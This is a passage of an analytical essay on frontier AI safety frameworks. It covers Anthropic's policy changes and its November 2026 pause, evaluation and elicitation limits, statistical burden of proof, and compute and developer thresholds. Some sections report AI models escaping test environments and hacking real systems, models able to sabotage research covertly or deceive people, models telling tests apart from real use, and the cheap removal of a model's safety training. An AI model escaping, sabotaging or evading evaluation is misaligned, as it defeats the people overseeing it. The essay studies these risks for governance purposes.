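| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability level | No general release until the company approves a safety case |

As written, OpenAI's rule has the clearest consequence, although it allows an exception based on rivals' releases. Under all three frameworks, the company that wants to release the model decides whether it has done enough.

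### Why requirements should rise with danger

The best argument for these rules is that safeguards do the most good where the possible harm is greatest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards for a model cost $50 million a year and that a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. If the safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack using the model by 0.1 percentage points, they prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, twice their cost. If the model could not help an attacker, they prevent nothing, and the cost might put a small developer out of business. Anthropic similarly wants whoever decides which companies must provide risk analyses to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

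Thresholds also seem to have made companies prepare earlier. Anthropic regards the pressure its policy created as a past success, and Williams and Freund note Karnofsky's account of how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards took. This evidence is not independent, since it comes from the company and the person who led the rewrite, but it is plausible because a vague promise to be careful would have given engineers no particular reason to finish the classifiers before the next model.

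### What these thresholds miss

A system can be very dangerous to patients without reaching any of these thresholds. Suppose Agent B writes 100 million dosing orders a year. If 8 in every 10,000 are harmful, that is 80,000 harmful orders, and if one in 50 of those kills the patient, 1,600 people die. At Agent A's error rate, 100 would die. But B cannot help anyone make a weapon, so a frontier framework requires nothing of its vendor.

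If A runs on a highly capable general model, that model's developer may need classifiers and tighter security, while the developer of the small model behind B needs neither. A government that relied only on frontier frameworks could therefore impose lighter requirements on the worse dosing agent.

This is not a reason to weaken the duties on A's underlying model, because its ability to help with weapons is a real danger. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and deals with other harms separately. It does not present the policy as a general safety standard, so falling below every threshold does not show that a model is safe enough for a hospital.

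One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how a system is deployed. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people. The same model could be below this threshold as a customer-service chatbot and above it when it helps train its successor. But the threshold concerns sabotage that could make a global catastrophe substantially more likely, so B's dosing errors would still not count.

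A framework can also miss a dangerous ability because the company left it off the list. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the company had previously kept under assessment. That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its hacking ability, but its policy has no separate threshold that requires it to.

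### Safety arguments that rest on weakness

For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage. If the risk is only just plausible, this argument may be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As models improve, it will probably need other support, such as monitoring, limits on what models can access, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive people.

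Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on sabotage by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then adds claims about the models' behaviour and Anthropic's safeguards. One limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

Developers can reasonably rely on a model's lack of capability here, because sabotaging a company's research without anyone noticing takes considerable skill. But they have to make the argument again for each more capable model, and like any inability argument, it does not cover accidents, such as an agent deleting important safety data by mistake.

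### The 2026 change at Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment covered the absolute risk from its own models and implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 dropped this language and moved some future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

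Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every leading developer, so if only the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. The careful ones would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

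The earlier promise was less absolute than it appeared, because Williams and Freund find an escape clause in the older versions. In 2023, it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic broadened it to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy instead starts from weaker safeguards, which can be strengthened depending on what competitors do.

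Version 3.4 sets out three commitments of this kind. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
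| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has an important weakness, because it applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models and four can show that theirs are safe. The fifth company's carelessness would release Anthropic from the commitment, even though the other four had shown that a higher standard was possible. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all stay careful, but if they were all careless, none would have to improve first.

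Anthropic's policy states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

### Matching better rivals and following worse ones

Anthropic calls the commitment in the bottom row "general upleveling". A single competitor with a better safeguard is enough to trigger it, even if other competitors are careless. It is somewhat like the pollution rules based on the best performers, except that Anthropic only has to make a significant effort to catch up and does not have to hold back a model in the meantime.

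The cost condition could also favour a poorly designed system. Suppose a competitor adds a monitor to its model for $5 million, but Anthropic would have to spend $50 million because its model's design makes monitoring difficult. Anthropic could not adopt the safeguard at a comparable cost, so the commitment would not apply. A better clause would follow EU pollution law and be based on the safeguard's cost to developers in general.

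OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by contrast, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

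Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. But the rival's model might be less reliable, harder to obtain or soon withdrawn. OpenAI could also easily stay "more protective" than a company with almost no safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI take less care because another developer designed a model poorly. The public announcement is probably the clause's most useful condition, because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

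### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

If C is what a company would lose by declaring a threshold crossed, q the chance that someone discovers an undeclared crossing, and F what the company would then lose, a company that cared only about money would declare it when

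C < q × F.

Suppose a company's model has crossed a capability threshold, and declaring this would cost the company $2 billion in safeguards and delay. If it keeps quiet, it has a 20% chance of being discovered and losing $5 billion in fines and business. The expected loss from keeping quiet is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of declaring, so the company keeps quiet. Version 3.0 addresses this mainly by lowering the cost of declaring. If that cost were only $500 million, the company would declare the threshold crossed.

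But a lower C also means the declaration accomplishes less. A regulator could instead raise q by putting independent evaluators inside the company. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, the expected loss from silence would be $2.5 billion, and the company would declare the threshold crossed with the original safeguards still in force. This would be better for safety. In February 2026 Anthropic could not bring this about across the industry, though it could have gone further with its own models.

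The incentive can affect evaluations even if no one lies. Deciding whether a model would "significantly help" an amateur make a weapon requires judgment, and a team may ask for one more test if it knows that a yes will delay the next release for months.

### How others judged the change

Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it might have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They prefer this last option to keeping commitments that the company would not follow, and they welcome the risk reports, especially because these cover models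 that only employees can use.

They are also seriously concerned that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies releasing the model would attract less attention. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the reports.

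Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. His complaint about reliance is strong even if the old promise was unrealistic, because someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause would not have expected a footnote to matter so much. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it.

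The new policy is probably more honest but less protective on paper. Whether it is less protective in practice depends on what Anthropic does when its safeguards are not good enough, a situation the company faced nine months later.

### Crossing the research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the company's policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. An observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets it, if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

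Doubling the pace has a precise meaning here. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, a year would bring as much progress as two normal years, or

9 × 9 = 81.

In a filing to the US securities regulator on 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document published the day before the filing had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, because the threshold can concern the pace of progress across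 several models.

Outsiders had already questioned whether the company was recognising the change in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had reported an acceleration by a factor of less than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. When the result is this close, an incentive to find one answer could easily affect the conclusion.

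Anthropic's declaration is some evidence that making declarations less burdensome worked. The evidence is not strong, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and some investors may like the prospect of faster research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He claims that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to potential investors as a competitive advantage.

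Techkoll also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It does not specify which part, but this very probably refers to the research threshold, which Anthropic had reported meeting nine days earlier.

Meeting that threshold does not by itself require a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to take these steps:

- carry out ambitious research on defending its models against the best-equipped attackers;
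- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from employees and from AI systems themselves;
- assess systematically how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings;
- make its own search for jailbreaks more effective than its reward programme for outsiders;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

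Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of matching or exceeding its outside testers at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Stronger recommendations also apply at this threshold, including better protection against theft and misuse by insiders, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

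### The November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, including a six-week delay and a separate pause on releases, which news reports sometimes confused. Johnson, for example, says the six-week delay applies to a model's release, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) report that it applies to pretraining, the initial stage of training.

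| Stage | What Anthropic did or promised | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next generation of models | Moved pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks, and longer if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
| Releasing new frontier models | Paused general release | Until it improves its misuse classifiers |
| Using one frontier model internally | Limited its use during further testing and work on monitoring and controls | No end date reported |
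| Using new frontier models for research on improving later ones | Introduced a waiting period | 14 days after training, possibly longer later |

Amodei explained that the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company applied the original if-then rule by holding those models back when capability had risen but the safeguards were not ready. The training delay was more general, and Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused it. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values.

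The policy does not seem to have forced these decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.4 would require a delay if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. But Amodei also said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition would be hard to meet. The other mandatory delay requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safety measures, which would be even harder to get.

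The pause weakens one argument for the February change, that a company cannot afford to slow down alone. Anthropic may be able to afford a pause of six weeks, but perhaps not one of a year. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. This is weak evidence, since other news could have moved the price, but investors evidently did not panic. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so on this point events have gone better than they expected.

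A voluntary pause still gives the public less protection than a binding one. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if progress is unsatisfactory, but Anthropic alone will decide what counts as satisfactory. If a competitor releases a much better model in December, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to conclude that its classifiers have improved enough.

Amodei proposes legislation that would, among other measures, let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for AI research because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted.

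Such a law would remove much of the case for promises that depend on what competitors do, though only within the United States, because every American developer would have to meet the same requirement. It would not cover Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts only six to 12 months behind most of the time. The decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold would also no longer belong to its developer, the company with the most to lose by admitting it.

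## Measuring capability: tests, compute thresholds and the burden of proof

Whether a company or a government decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to rely on tests. If ĥ is the hazardous capability that testers manage to find, the if-then rule in practice becomes

if ĥ ≥ T, then the safeguards for T are due.

Testers can easily miss something a model can do, so the measured value ĥ is often lower than the true value h. A developer benefits from a low score because it avoids the cost of the safeguards if its model scores below the threshold. Even without cheating, a developer that tests carelessly may get lighter obligations than one that tests an identical model well.

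Measurements of safety competence usually err in the other direction. Under the hospital's limit of 1 harmful order per 10,000, Agent B's vendor has a reason to test B on easy patients to make it look good. But if the rule required only that each system perform as well as it can, the vendor would also benefit from a low score, because the regulator would then expect less of B.

### Elicitation

Before testing a model, testers have to decide how much computing power it may use on each task. They usually set a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much this budget affects performance on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model can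 complete 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

If a law required safeguards for any model with a horizon of 8 hours, those models would be exempt when tested on the smaller budget and covered when tested on the larger one. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit in earlier work to keep its results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understated what models could do. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

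Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by a similar amount on expert-level questions from many fields. (The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.) Scores barely moved on a test of medical conversations. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it ran out of tokens. To find out which, testers have to raise the budget until the score stops rising. Even then, the model might score higher with different tools.

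Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A test with a fixed token budget could therefore understate the capabilities of each generation by more than the last.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a provider's own evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability, because others may get more out of the model with better software, more computing power or a better sense of its strengths. It recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they ran the tests. A regulator could then at least see when a provider had tested a model on a tiny budget.

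Academic research is not a dependable substitute. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers that could be ranked, the median one tested a model well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. The study did not repeat the experiments with better models, so it is unknown how many conclusions would change. But a regulator who read in a journal that AI cannot do something would need to check which model the researchers had tested, and how.

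### Weak tests and later improvements

A generous budget does not make up for a faulty test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers to leading physics tests. They found broken evaluations and models already scoring near the maximum. In a test of a dangerous skill, a grader who marked right answers wrong would understate the model's ability and delay the safeguards that depend on the result.

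The format of a test can also mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how measured safety changes with the format and with the "scaffold", the software that connects a model to tools and divides up its work. It predicts that multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge would give a wrong picture of the risk. The prediction extrapolates from tests of other properties, but it is plausible because someone building a weapon needs help with a long practical project rather than with multiple-choice questions. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a low score is less informative.

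These problems seem to be getting worse. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research was already a close call in July.

Even an accurate test describes a model only as it was when it was tested. Users can later connect the model to better tools, give it more tokens as prices fall, or retrain it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing power. They conclude that an evaluation of a published model does not apply to the versions other people make from it. A developer that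 keeps its weights private can retest the model and add safeguards, but published weights cannot be taken back, so a developer that plans to publish should find out before release what others could turn the model into.

A safety margin can allow for some of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends building margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. AISI's figures suggest the margin might need to be large. If a bigger budget can raise a model's horizon from 2 hours to 14, safeguards meant for a 14-hour model have to start when the low-budget test shows 2 hours. But a margin that large would also impose safeguards on many models that never become dangerous, so it is usually better to run the bigger-budget test.

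### Peak and dependable performance

Hazard thresholds concern a model's peak performance, while safe operation depends on consistency. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

chance of succeeding every time = p^k.

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, which may be all an attacker needs. But it has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times, and a hospital needs every order to be safe.

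The attacker also has to recognise the working answer. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on expert-level questions, repeated attempts added about 25 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. A hacker can often tell within seconds whether an attack has worked, but someone making a biological weapon may have to wait weeks and take serious risks to find out. So a model's best answer out of a hundred probably overstates how much it would help the weapon maker.

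*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between peak and consistent performance on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

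Arithmetic alone would produce some drop of this kind, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, it reveals a weakness that a peak score would hide completely, because the same five models, given four chances, solved something in every group. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text, so using more tokens may raise a model's peak score without making it dependable.

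Tests of dependability should resemble ordinary work. Developers usually choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that results on such prompts may not match a model's behaviour in real use. Its method takes real conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. A hospital could do something similar by running B on last year's patient records. This method is weak at testing new uses, because old records contain no examples of them.

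### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that B's vendor tests it on 1,000 orders and none is harmful. This sounds reassuring, but if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean orders, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or 30 per 10,000, thirty times the hospital's limit. B, with its actual rate of 8 per 10,000, has a 45% chance of completing this test without a failure. To show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the vendor would need about 30,000 clean trials. For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same calculation gives 3 billion clean hours.

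Requiring 30,000 clean trials would be too strict for Agent A, which complies with the limit. At 0.5 harmful orders per 10,000, A would average 1.5 harmful orders in 30,000 trials and have only a 22% chance of producing none. A larger test that allows some failures is fairer. In 300,000 trials, the regulator could accept up to 20 harmful orders and still be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit. A would then pass about 92% of the time. If a pharmacist checked every order at the earlier price of $2 each, the test would cost $600,000.

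The calculation assumes independent trials. If the vendor reworded each of 300 patients' records a hundred times, it would have 30,000 orders but far fewer independent trials, because B would keep making the same mistake with the same patients. The graders also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 safe orders as harmful, they would report about 10 false alarms per 10,000 orders, twenty times A's true rate. An update to the agent can also make the old results obsolete.

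### Who has to prove what

A small test leaves a wide range of failure rates possible, and the regulator's default determines who benefits from this uncertainty. The regulator can allow an agent unless someone shows that it exceeds the limit, or bar it unless someone shows that it meets the limit. The table applies both defaults to the dosing agents, with 95% confidence as the standard of proof.

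| Test | Agent | Chance of approval if allowed unless shown unsafe | Chance of approval if barred unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 orders | A | Over 99% | 0% |
| 1,000 orders | B | 81% | 0% |
| 300,000 orders | A | Over 99% | 92% |
| 300,000 orders | B | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

If the regulator has to prove that B is unsafe, a small test will usually fail to do so. One harmful order in 1,000 isn't enough proof, because an agent exactly at the limit would produce at least one about 10% of the time. The regulator needs at least two harmful orders, and B produces that many only 19% of the time. If the vendor has to prove that its agent is safe, no agent can be approved on the basis of a small test, so the vendor has a reason to pay for a bigger one.

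Barring agents until their vendors prove them safe can also harm patients. While A's vendor gathers evidence, doctors may go on writing 5 harmful orders per 10,000. The hospital could reduce this harm by letting A write orders under pharmacist review, which would protect patients while providing the trials.

Nobody can run 30,000 trials of a biological attack, so a developer deciding whether a model could help with one has to rely on indirect evidence and judgment. Let π be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, K the cost of the safeguards, and D the expected harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when

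π × D > K, or π > K/D.

In the earlier example, safeguards costing $50 million a year prevented $100 million of expected harm, so they would be worthwhile if the model was more likely than not to have crossed the threshold. If they prevented $1 billion of harm, a 5% chance would be enough. So for the worst harms, it makes sense to apply safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger. For minor harms, this default would waste a lot of money.

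Anthropic followed the cautious default when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it continued to study the model with the safeguards in place. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

Other developers soon did much the same. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That July, for example, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent did. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about automated research was also partly precautionary.

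These decisions are encouraging because they cost the companies money and did not delay protections while the evidence was unclear. But each company still judged for itself whether it had ruled out the danger. A developer that has to prove its model harmless also has a reason to test only enough to look thorough. Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign models to risk tiers, and that body could place a system in a stricter tier until its developer supplied evidence of safety. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly calls for outside testers with enough resources to attempt the elicitation that a provider cannot do alone. Without them, developers could meet a stricter default by adding documentation instead of improving their tests.

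### Compute and revenue thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly avoided basing a law's coverage on tests like these, and instead use proxies, especially the number of computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and cannot reduce it by testing badly.

| Law | What triggers it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | Extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks |
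| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The larger developers must publish safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Compute and revenue, also with a $500 million revenue line | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |

The EU combines a compute threshold with a burden of proof. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to provide the evidence. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This seems sensible, because the threshold determines only who has to make the argument.

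California's revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue doesn't measure danger or competence. A start-up can spend billions on a powerful model before it earns much. A company could also stay under $500 million in revenue because its product was poor and sold badly, even if the underlying model was as dangerous as a competitor's.

A clear trigger is also of limited use if the resulting duties are vague. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Each of the 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

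### Why proxies go out of date

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most detailed case against compute thresholds. Its main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and the time it spent reasoning before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

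AISI's later results support this argument. A trained model can complete far longer tasks when it can use more tokens, even though its training compute stays the same, so a law that counts only training operations does not account for the difference.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the number is harder to define than it looks. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or keep training a model after release. It may also use a large model to discover a more efficient design for a small one. A law must specify which of these operations count, and developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not count the computing power used to run the model.

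A fixed threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper. More companies will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators could spend scarce time on them. Updating the threshold helps, but not if training compute has become a poor guide to danger. Toh and Jain propose a useful compromise in which compute can set a minimum level of control but never a maximum. A large training run would bring a model under closer scrutiny, but a small one would not exempt a model that performed dangerously in tests.

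A law could refer to dangerous capabilities directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from investigating their own models. It would also require agreement on which properties are dangerous and how to measure them during training, when they are hardest to assess.

### Rules that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to large developers. Their sample text covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They expect companies' spending to change more slowly than models do and to be easier for generalist officials to follow. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if internal processes fail. By contrast, drugs, which regulators approve one at a time, do not normally change after they leave the factory.

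This approach covers dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. The danger might also come from using two of its models together, one that can act independently but has little knowledge of biology and a weaker one that has a great deal.

A spending threshold can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A specialised biological model may cost far less than $1 billion to train, and a small group can modify a powerful model whose weights someone else has published. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that regulating developers should replace every other kind of regulation. A spending threshold would work better if regulators could also designate particular models, as the EU can.

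Covering the developer also removes only part of the incentive to test badly. A company that spends $1 billion cannot escape the law with a low score, but if the law requires stronger safeguards only for models that cross a capability threshold, the company still saves money if its tests find less capability. The law would have to impose some duties regardless of the score, such as giving outside testers access, protecting the weights and reporting incidents. The law would not cover Agent B's vendor, which spends far less than $1 billion, so the hospital would still need its own limit on harmful orders.
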